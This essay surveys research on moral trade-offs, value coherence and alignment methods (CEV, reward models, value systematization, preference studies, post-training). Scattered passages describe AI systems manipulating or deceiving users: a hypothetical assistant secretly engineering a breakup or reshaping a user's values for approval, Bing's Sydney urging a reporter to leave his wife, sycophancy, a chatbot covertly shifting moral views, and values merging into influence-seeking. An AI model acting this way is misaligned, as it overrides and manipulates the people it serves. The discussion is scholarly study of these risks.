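Readers who condemned Robert's choice couldn't propose a compromise, but the 21 scenarios in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* allowed one. Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. Bombing more enemy civilians would end the war sooner and save more soldiers on both sides. In most scenarios people could spare every civilian, minimise total deaths, or choose something in between, and 71% compromised at least once.

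The compromises were highly consistent. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves across the 21 scenarios, while simulated participants who chose at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times. Part of this consistency is automatic, because a person who always spares every civilian can't contradict herself. But among participants who compromised, 59% still had no contradictions, and 92% had seven or fewer.

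Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a utility function to the average answers. With one parameter rounded to 2, an outcome's score is

√(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved),

where w is the weight on civilians. It came out at 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war and at 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. In a scenario with 3 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk, the formula gives these scores:

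| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Score if neither group was willing | Score if the soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1 | 4 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

A compromise scores highest in both columns because the square roots make the first million lives saved in a group count for more than the last. The best compromise favours the civilians more when the soldiers have volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues believe that the mind builds such a function for each situation and then discards it. Between versions, 78% of participants changed their answers. One utility function can cover both versions if the outcomes specify who volunteered, though someone who saw only the number of deaths might call these participants fickle.

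The study was partly a test of the psychologist Joshua Greene's idea that the prospect of killing an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against anything else. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) answers that people's compromises were consistent, and that no version of Greene's theory explains this consistency.

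Some everyday inconsistency may be orderly in the same way. A teacher who criticizes one pupil frankly and flatters another may be weighing honesty against kindness each time. According to *Selective (dis)honesty*, observers sometimes value this sensitivity to others' needs more than rigid honesty.

Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies in which 719 people judged two actions: killing one person directly to save many, and killing one indirectly to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the actions separately, but the order reversed when they compared them side by side. Unlike whether a war's soldiers volunteered, the layout of a questionnaire isn't a reason to change a moral judgment. A theorist could make these answers coherent by adding the layout to the description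 of the outcome, but then almost any pattern of answers would count as coherent.

The war study also made balancing easier than it usually is. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* observes that real life doesn't offer clear-cut death tolls to trade, and that it is uncertain how far people make such trade-offs when nobody spells them out. The study also traded lives only against other lives, so people who weighed them calmly might still have refused to weigh Johnny against $1 million. And the researchers asked participants which solution felt right, but not how they felt about the people they had sacrificed. A participant could have answered all 21 questions without a contradiction and still have thought, as Williams would, that she owed something to the dead.

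Leda Cosmides, one of the researchers, told UC Santa Barbara that people with duties to children, elderly parents and friends would often have done better, in evolutionary terms, by partly meeting each duty than by completely neglecting one. Ruth, for example, might watch the first act and then drive to her father, if a neighbour can sit with him until she arrives. No experiment has tested whether such compromises helped our ancestors leave more descendants. If they did, the benefit came from balancing the duties well, which someone with fully coherent preferences could also do.

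## Which alignment methods push values toward coherence?

Designers have to tell an AI system what people want, and most ways of doing this replace a person's conflicting values with more consistent ones. Sometimes designers intend this coherence, but it can also result from a mathematical shortcut or emerge unintentionally during training. The methods also differ in whether they make the AI's values coherent or the person's.

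### Asking what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A has respected Fred's decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

CEV applies this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

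This process would remove some inner conflicts. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it leaves the killing out of his volition. By the same reasoning, it would probably favor Ruth's phone rule over her habit of reading messages under the table, if she really wishes she kept the rule.

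Other conflicts, which Yudkowsky calls "muddle", would remain. His example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky's rules for combining people's wishes give muddled preferences less weight, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If value pluralists are right that some conflicts remain however much a person learns, people who feel those conflicts would have less influence than people with simpler values.

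Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), the AI should leave options open when humanity's wishes diverge. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky doubted some of these rules before he finished writing the proposal. He meant CEV only as a starting procedure that humanity's predicted wishes could replace with a better one, and he worried that rules requiring compromise would make it too hard to replace.

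CEV thus aims for coherence in humanity's predicted wishes, but actual people can stay as they are. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should set a few background rules for the world rather than manage individual lives. He also thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them, because they should work out their own philosophies. His list of things worth protecting in human nature even includes naughtiness. Ruth could remain muddled, though a less muddled version of her would help shape the world she lives in.

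However, there may be many less muddled versions of a person's values. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. This view would be easy to apply to a robot with a built-in utility function, because engineers could make the robot better informed without changing the function. People have no such function, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. Idealisation is supposed to turn that tangle into coherent values, so different ways of idealising the same person can produce different values.

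The order of events might matter, for instance. Suppose the idealised Ruth has to read every relevant book before deciding whether to resign. If she starts with the memoir of a doctor whose night work saved lives, a later book about absent parents may strike her as self-pity. If she reads the books in the opposite order, the doctor's memoir may strike her as an excuse. Both versions of Ruth have the same information, yet one resigns and the other stays. Carlsmith also doubts that more information would settle such questions. If Ruth can't work out from the facts she has now how to weigh two things she values for their own sake, she may not be able to work it out from a complete set of facts either.

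Ruth could choose the procedure herself, but she may be torn about that too. Leaving the choice to her idealised self is circular, because the procedure determines who that self is. Requiring the idealised self to approve of the procedure doesn't help much, since a thoroughly brainwashed person would also approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also asks why consistency should eliminate a person's other values instead of competing with them as one value among many, though he thinks more can be said for giving it a special place.

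Yudkowsky considered that there might be several endpoints and didn't much mind which one people reached, as long as it was a nice place to live. Carlsmith accepts that the endpoints may have a lot in common. Hardly any idealised version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, for example. Idealisation is therefore more useful for ruling out terrible choices than for settling close ones, which fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing an outcome should need less agreement than promoting one. But whether Ruth should resign is a close question. An AI that picked one idealised Ruth and followed her advice would be making the choice for the real Ruth, and Carlsmith thinks that people partly create who they are by making such choices.

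### One score for every answer

CEV is still only a proposal, whereas developers have used reward models to train widely used chatbots. To turn people's choices between two answers to the same prompt into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

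Here s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the scores of the two answers, and the chance that a person chooses one over the other depends only on the difference between them. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The developers adjust the scores until these chances match people's choices as closely as possible, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

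Giving each answer to a prompt a single score defines a utility function over those answers, so their ranking is transitive and complete even if the preferences of the people who compared them were not. Ruth preferred post A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose an assistant recommends each pair to her 100 times, and she picks the one she prefers 70 times. A 70% chance requires a lead of about 0.85, so A would have to score 0.85 more than B, B 0.85 more than C, and C 0.85 more than A. No set of scores can meet all three requirements, because A would have to score about 2.5 more than itself.

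The formula fits best when all three posts have the same score, because each wins exactly half of its comparisons (70 of 100 against one rival and 30 of 100 against the other). The reward model then predicts a 50% chance for every pair, as if Ruth didn't care which post she got.

An uneven cycle can produce a more misleading result. Suppose Ruth picks A over B 90 times out of 100, and the other figures stay at 70.

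| Comparison | Even cycle: Ruth's choices | Even cycle: model's prediction | Uneven cycle: Ruth's choices | Uneven cycle: model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 70% | 43% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 70% | 43% |

The best-fitting scores are now about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. They imply that Ruth mildly prefers A to C and C to B, but she usually chose C over A and B over C. The ranking contradicts her in two of the three pairs, and a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to recommend A. Developers could discover the problem by checking the predictions pair by pair, but not from the scores alone.

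Developers usually pool the choices of many people, which can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are coherent. If a third of pharmacists rank the posts A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The formula again gives the three posts equal scores, even though every pharmacist has a firm ranking.

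The same loss of information can make ambivalence look like indifference. Suppose Ruth and her colleague each compare an answer that helps them stay in the job with one that helps them resign. Ruth is torn and picks each answer half the time. Her colleague does the same because he or she doesn't care. The two answers get equal scores in both cases.

Further comparisons could reveal a difference between Ruth and her colleague. The assistant could add an answer about moving to day shifts, which would let Ruth keep the work she loves without the nights she dreads. She might choose it over either of the other answers 95% of the time, while her colleague keeps choosing at random. The new answer would then score about 2.9 higher than the others for Ruth and no higher for her colleague. But staying and resigning would still have equal scores for both people, and Ruth's scores would not show that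 she has strong reasons both to stay and to resign.

Developers assume coherence for convenience. They want a single number for training to raise, so they treat a person's wavering as noise around a fixed score, though some researchers have built preference models that allow cycles. This makes the values the AI learns to serve coherent, but the person's own values don't change unless the AI's advice changes them. The scoring also requires less coherence than it might seem to, because a reward model takes the prompt into account and can favour frankness in one conversation and kindness in another.

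### Simpler values during training

An AI's values might also become more coherent without its developers intending it. *Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes how an agent could replace several values with a simpler one that covers them all. Ngo compares this to the way physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

A scientist who simplifies a theory has to keep it consistent with the data, while an agent that simplifies its values has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values and goals it already has. Utilitarians, who put simplicity first, begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This gives them clear answers where their earlier values conflicted, but they have to accept some conclusions that most people reject.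 Someone more conservative might make a smaller change, such as extending her concern for her neighbours to strangers. In many areas people hardly simplify their values at all. For example, few feel any need for a theory that unifies their tastes in food. Ngo warns against assuming that AIs will be as systematic as moral philosophers.

In Ngo's sketch, early training gives an AI a mixture of values, such as obedience, honesty and curiosity. Several forces then push the AI to simplify them. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers add techniques that strengthen this tendency because it helps models apply what they have learned to new tasks. If developers also reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions it can describe briefly. Other forces favour keeping existing values. Training normally changes a network in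 small steps, and developers want models whose behaviour doesn't suddenly shift. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are, because brains have tighter limits on size and data, so they need to simplify more.

An AI's values could merge in good or bad ways. An AI that valued obedience and human morality might merge them into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions, which is close to CEV. One that valued emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might merge them into the goal of gaining influence over people. If all but one of an AI's values have merged, Ngo suggests that further training might discard the one that didn't fit, because it adds a lot of complexity for its size.

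An assistant that has learned to respect promises, care for the sick and protect children might come to treat all three as ways of increasing welfare. It could quickly advise Ruth to go to her father on Thursday. But it would recommend that she explain herself to her daughter on Friday only if the explanation made somebody better off. Bernard Williams would say that Ruth owes her daughter the explanation either way, because she broke a promise.

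In this process, the AI's values become coherent as a side effect of training. Ngo calls the account vague and high-level, and it includes no experiment. It gives researchers a reason to measure how coherent trained models' preferences are, which they have since done, but it isn't evidence that the process happens.

### Testing and training for consistency

Other researchers want AI models to be morally consistent and have built tests for it. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early example, used a language model to paraphrase each of 10,000 moral questions five times and collected answers from 11 models. It then generated the rule of thumb behind each answer (such as "you should give money to the poor") and measured how similar a model's answers and rules were across the paraphrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest for consistency, with 0.681, ahead of the newer GPT-4 with 0.641.

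These models are long out of date, but two findings still matter. On two other benchmarks, one for truthfulness and one for common sense, more accurate models weren't reliably more consistent. In a separate test on 500 selected questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.438 to 0.548 when the researchers gave it a human-written rule of thumb to follow, though a bad rule might have raised the score just as much. Bonagiri and colleagues treat agreement with human morals as a separate problem to solve afterwards.

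Consistency across paraphrases is also different from coherence. Suppose a model is asked about Ruth's Thursday in several wordings and always answers that both promises bind her and neither outranks the other. Its answers are perfectly consistent, although its preferences are incomplete. A consistency test therefore needn't penalise an AI for recognising a conflict, but a badly designed test can.

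Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, argue that coherence is a prerequisite for alignment. They say a model must be able to reproduce its own moral reasoning before anyone can meaningfully give it other people's values. They tested three small open models on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three questions based on each of three ethical theories, which focus on duties, outcomes and character. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

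The highest reported contradiction rate was 78%, or seven of the nine pairs in one scenario under one theory. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

In the scenario with the highest rate, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. One question described the lie as violating the universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as rigid rule-following at the expense of a duty to protect her. Each ended by asking whether "this" was morally correct, so the questions differed in more than wording.

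The model Llama replied to the first that the answer depended on motives and consequences, and to the second that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and on the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the two conditions don't mean the same thing. Most readers would probably see one divided judgment worded two ways. If developers trained a model to avoid "contradictions" like this one, they might teach it to stop expressing mixed judgments.

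Some of the other conflicts are more convincing. For example, Llama's answers described sharing library funding among small branches as an obligation when the question stressed the needs of rural readers, but presented favouring the busy branches as possibly justified when the question stressed total library use.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training a model not to change its verdicts would have the most effect in cases where a thoughtful person might be torn. Four models judged 2,939 real-life conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with nearly 30,000 altered versions. The models changed their verdicts more often in cases where their verdicts had already varied before any alteration, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. These tended to be cases open to several plausible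 judgments. A model could become stable in such cases by always picking the same side or by always saying that the case is close, but only saying that it is close would preserve the conflict.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels, and it became more decisive. They used a logic program to check that each dilemma contained a real conflict. The model wrote arguments about the dilemmas and compared them in pairs, and the researchers rewarded it for the ones it judged better. Its judgments of quality resembled those of human raters.

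On separate benchmarks, the trained model gave more decisive answers, and the order of the options affected its choices less. But it still sometimes told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy) and changed its judgment when a question was framed differently. The researchers conclude that training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment.

Bonagiri, Nokhiz and their colleagues sought consistency, while in the experiment with the novels, decisiveness was a side effect of rewarding good arguments. All three studies concern the AI's answers and not the user's values, but a model that is both decisive and sycophantic could serve Ruth worse than one that wavers. After a bad shift, it might firmly advise her to resign, and after a good one, it might just as firmly advise her to stay.

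### A person who isn't aligned with herself

Kulveit and Hadshar think that most alignment research neglects a more basic difficulty, which they call the self-unalignment problem. Alignment is a relation between an AI and a person, so one can also ask whether the person is aligned with herself. They argue that under most definitions of alignment, she either clearly isn't or it is hard to tell. In their model, a person has parts with conflicting wishes, and a rule combines those wishes into action. Designers who don't plan for this conflict still end up dealing with it in some way, and Kulveit and Hadshar describe three.

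Some designers align the AI with the combining rule's output, which is what the person says and does. Reward models largely do this, since they learn from choices. The AI then neglects any part of the person that the others usually outweigh. A capable AI may also learn how the parts produce the person's approval, and that changing them can win it more approval. The assistant that makes a user more productive by weakening his interest in everything except work poses this danger. It simplifies the user's own values, which neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor Ngo's process requires.

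Other designers would align the AI with the separate parts of a person. The AI would learn what each part wants and replace the person's own way of combining those wants with a better one, such as a more efficient form of bargaining. The assistant that books a horrible holiday to bring on a breakup works this way. It reasons that its user stays with his partner only because he is afraid of living alone, that he could get over this fear by staying with his friend Pete, and that he would secretly prefer someone less selfish.

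Each step of this reasoning might be correct. But the man's own way of weighing his wishes let his fear and attachment keep him in the relationship, and the assistant has overruled it without telling him. Yudkowsky warned people against acting on a guess about what a friend really wants unless the friend would readily agree with it, though he also thought that different precautions apply to a powerful AI.

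A third approach is to have the AI learn everything about the person at once, including the person's parts, the rule that combines them and the person's picture of the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think something like this happens in large language models, and that designers get it by default if they ignore the problem. This approach leaves open what the AI should do next. If the AI gives every part more computing power, values that are easy to compute may gain influence relative to values that are hard to compute. The outcome could then depend more on how the system works than on what the person originally wanted.

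Kulveit and Hadshar argue that almost any behaviour can count as aligned with a person with conflicting wishes if nobody has said which of those wishes the AI should serve. Their example is a conversation in which Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people saw a chatbot out of control, and the reporter presumably wanted to stay married. But he also wanted a shocking, memorable story, and the conversation gave him one. Kulveit and Hadshar don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

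Kulveit and Hadshar also find problems with the obvious remedies. An AI could ask Ruth which of her wishes she wants to win, but her answers may also conflict, and there may be many stable ways to reconcile them. It could also let her parts bargain. Critch proved a theorem about an AI that serves several parties with different beliefs. If no change to the AI's policy could benefit one party without hurting another, the policy must gradually give priority to the party whose beliefs best predict what the AI observes. If one part of Ruth expects her father to fall and another expects him to be fine, frequent falls would give the anxious part more influence because it predicted well, regardless of how much its concerns mattered to her. Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". They think CEV at least aims at the right problem, but they don't see how to turn it into a training objective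 or code.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, thinks that people should expect several stable outcomes and needn't worry about this, since many of them may be good. He argues that any method that claims to find a unique answer must be favouring one at some step, and he would concentrate on building a reasoning process that people can trust by their own standards. Kulveit replied that he was less worried about the number of outcomes than about designers who don't understand the process they have started and may therefore end up with a bad outcome. The two positions are compatible. If several resolutions of Ruth's conflict are equally faithful to her values, an AI can't use those values to choose between them. Unless she chooses for herself, the designers or accidents of training will determine the result.

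## Do current AI models have coherent values, and do they change their users'?

Ngo expects training to make an AI's values more coherent. Researchers test how coherent a language model's preferences are by having it choose between many pairs of options and checking whether its choices are consistent with one another. In these studies, a "preference" is only a stable tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

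### Choosing between two outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as the user receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility function that allows for some wavering:

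chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much the utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. If the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices are close to coherent.

A fitted utility function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When choices are random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes form a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60%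 of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny this preference if asked directly, an inconsistency we would call hypocrisy in a person.

The evidence for transitivity is better than the evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model may answer decisively because it has to pick an option. A model that had no ranking of Ruth's two promises would still have to answer "A" or "B".

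A model can also state a preference without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of Quora-style questions, chose one from each pair and answered it. More capable models tended to make fewer cyclic choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A (a correlation of −0.67).

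Part of this pattern arises because some models tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. The researchers randomised the positions, so such choices are close to coin flips. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a version based only on the models' rank order (−0.43) was no longer significant. In another experiment, with professional tasks such as those of estate agents and engineers, dropping the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which was not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include all the models, because choosing by position is incoherent too. That is fair, but it means that some of the apparent growth in coherence may only be a decline in answering multiple-choice questions by position.

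### Varying the options step by step

Fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes doesn't show how a model will respond when an outcome changes slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of one outcome, ordered from worst to best. A ladder about Ruth's hospital, for example, might run from a slightly kinder night rota to the end of compulsory night shifts. Models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement.

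On average, only 59.5% of the resulting seven-point curves passed. When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually identify an improvement even though it didn't always affect their other choices.

Larger models didn't reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4. Letting a model reason before it answered usually helped, although it made GLM-4.5 worse.

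| Model | Curves passing without reasoning | Curves passing with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

These results seem to contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. Four invented curves show the difference.

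| Curve | Wins out of 20, from worst version to best | Passes? | Contains a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2, 4, 7, 11, 13, 15, 18 | Yes | No |
| Small dip | 17, 18, 19, 18, 19, 20, 20 | No | No |
| Reversal | 12, 13, 8, 14, 15, 16, 18 | No | Yes |
| Flat | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No |

The curve with a small dip fails because of one lost comparison, although the model chose the ladder's statement nearly every time. Only the reversal contains a cycle, in which the model prefers the third version to the second, the second to the other statement, and the other statement to the third. If each of a curve's six steps had an independent one-in-twelve chance of dipping, about 59% of curves would pass, roughly the average Ajayi and colleagues found. A model can therefore fail this test often even if it follows the ladders most of the time and rarely forms a cycle among unrelated outcomes.

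The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes even though the model didn't respond to any improvement. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also had unusually flat curves.

Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where around 40% of curves passed, and best on life and species, where 68% passed without reasoning and 89% with it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, the inconsistency would come from differences between many writers, and wouldn't show that a model has captured any one writer's mixed feelings.

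### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. Each model was told that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. AI judges compared the pieces without seeing the promised outcomes.

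Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because pieces written after they were simply urged to do well won 76.8%. They also took the sponsor into account, since the promise of a harmful outcome made their work worse.

A stable ranking is compatible with this lack of effort. Ruth could rank ten charities without contradicting herself and still fill prescriptions no faster when the hospital promised a donation to her favourite. Her ranking only describes what she would choose if asked, and the same may be true of the models' rankings. But a promise in a prompt may be a weak incentive, and a model that acts for weeks with money and tools might show motives that don't appear in a writing competition.

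A single question can't show whether preferences last, either. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that developers increasingly train models to behave consistently, but that models' personas still drift over long conversations.

Together, the studies suggest that capable models have fairly transitive preferences among clearly different outcomes, but many inconsistencies among similar ones. They don't confirm Ngo's explanation for this coherence, which is that several values merge into a simpler one. A model could also reach a coherent ranking by balancing many separate values, as the people who judged how to end a war seem to have done.

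### Does training narrow a model's values?

Coherence and variety are different properties of a model's values. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured variety using 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had posted 51,776 verdicts with reasons, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked models for the same number of verdicts and reasons, and sorted the values mentioned into 60 kinds.

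The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models matched people's verdicts well when people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, GPT models and people differed by about 34 percentage points in how often they called the behaviour acceptable, often because a model kept giving the same verdict.

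This comparison is a little unfair, because it compares one model's repeated answers with answers from many people. If Ruth judged the same dilemma 32 times, she would repeat herself too. But many people may consult the same model, and then its narrow range of answers matters more than hers. Mixing models from several developers helped only slightly, reducing the difference in the most divided cases to about 30 points.

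Russo and colleagues also gave models a sample of the values people tend to raise on each topic. This brought the models' judgments 64.3% closer to people's and made the models' values 13.1% more diverse. The models could evidently express more values than they did by default.

The study can't say why the defaults are narrow, since it didn't compare models before and after training. One suspect is post-training, the stage in which developers turn a system that predicts text into an assistant. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how it can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. If developers reward high scores but penalise the model for straying from its starting behaviour, the ideal result is

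new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e<sup>β × score</sup>,

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model starts out advising Ruth to put her father first half the time and her daughter first the other half, and 60% of raters prefer the advice that favours the father. The Bradley–Terry formula gives that advice a lead of about 0.41. Training then has the following effect.

| β | Advice that favours the father | Advice that favours the daughter |
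|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

Nobody in this example has decided that the minority is wrong. Training has simply magnified a small difference in scores.

Dierking and colleagues then trained three models on everyday decisions that pit one cultural value against its opposite, such as individual autonomy against the good of the group, and rewarded only one side. With the simplest method, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

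More worryingly, the models became worse at taking the other side when told to. They mostly failed because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value, and they rarely refused outright. Further training on recognising the two sides restored much of the lost ability, mostly without changing the model's default view. So a developer may be able to give a model firm views without making it unable to recognise other people's. The experiment exaggerates what happens in ordinary products, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, because developers usually train on many values at once.

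Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used more realistic mixtures, training models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0 to 100%. On the questions covered by the training, every sequence of training methods they tried produced models more lopsided than the data. Letting the models reason before answering kept them close to the original proportions. A second round of imitating balanced examples removed an existing lean, but learning from balanced comparisons between answers left most of it in place.

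But post-training doesn't always push a model towards one side. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. The models acquired most of their stances early, while learning to imitate example answers. Training a small Llama model on real conversations with an older chatbot raised its probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on artificial examples instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

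Training on comparisons between better and worse answers usually changed these stances less, because the two answers in a standard dataset expressed nearly the same values. Stances on abortion shifted by at most 13 points, though one method moved support for action on climate change by 27. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, training on the comparisons could reshape a model's stances.

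A model that gives strong arguments on both sides of the immigration debate could count as neutral, and so could one that declines to discuss it. The figures therefore show that values drift during training, but not whether the model has become better or worse at expressing ambivalence.

### Does AI advice change people's judgments?

Narrow values in a model matter more if its users adopt them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas about sacrificing some lives to save others. Some answered alone, and others first heard answers that went against what most people there would say. The answers came from six actors on a video call, from a supposed AI that gave only its verdicts, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

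On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. A few words of justification made one AI about as influential as a unanimous group. The "AI" was a set of recordings, but the result still matters because participants believed it was real. The study doesn't show whether the influence lasted.

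Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did check whether the changes lasted, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In Hong Kong, 53 people used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

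| Ratings | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for stricter judgment | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the manipulation. The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. This drift could explain the change in ratings, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out. The sample was small, and only 26 people had ratings low enough for the chatbot to push them upwards. The study tested a chatbot that had been told to persuade, and ordinary advice may have quite a different effect.

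A chatbot that disagrees with people can also change their opinions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their opinions more after talking to a chatbot that opposed them than after talking to either of two other kinds. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own side of a political issue against an AI softened their stance and came to think better of their opponents. Their views on three other issues stayed the same, which is some evidence against the fear that a single conversation will make a person's values more consistent.

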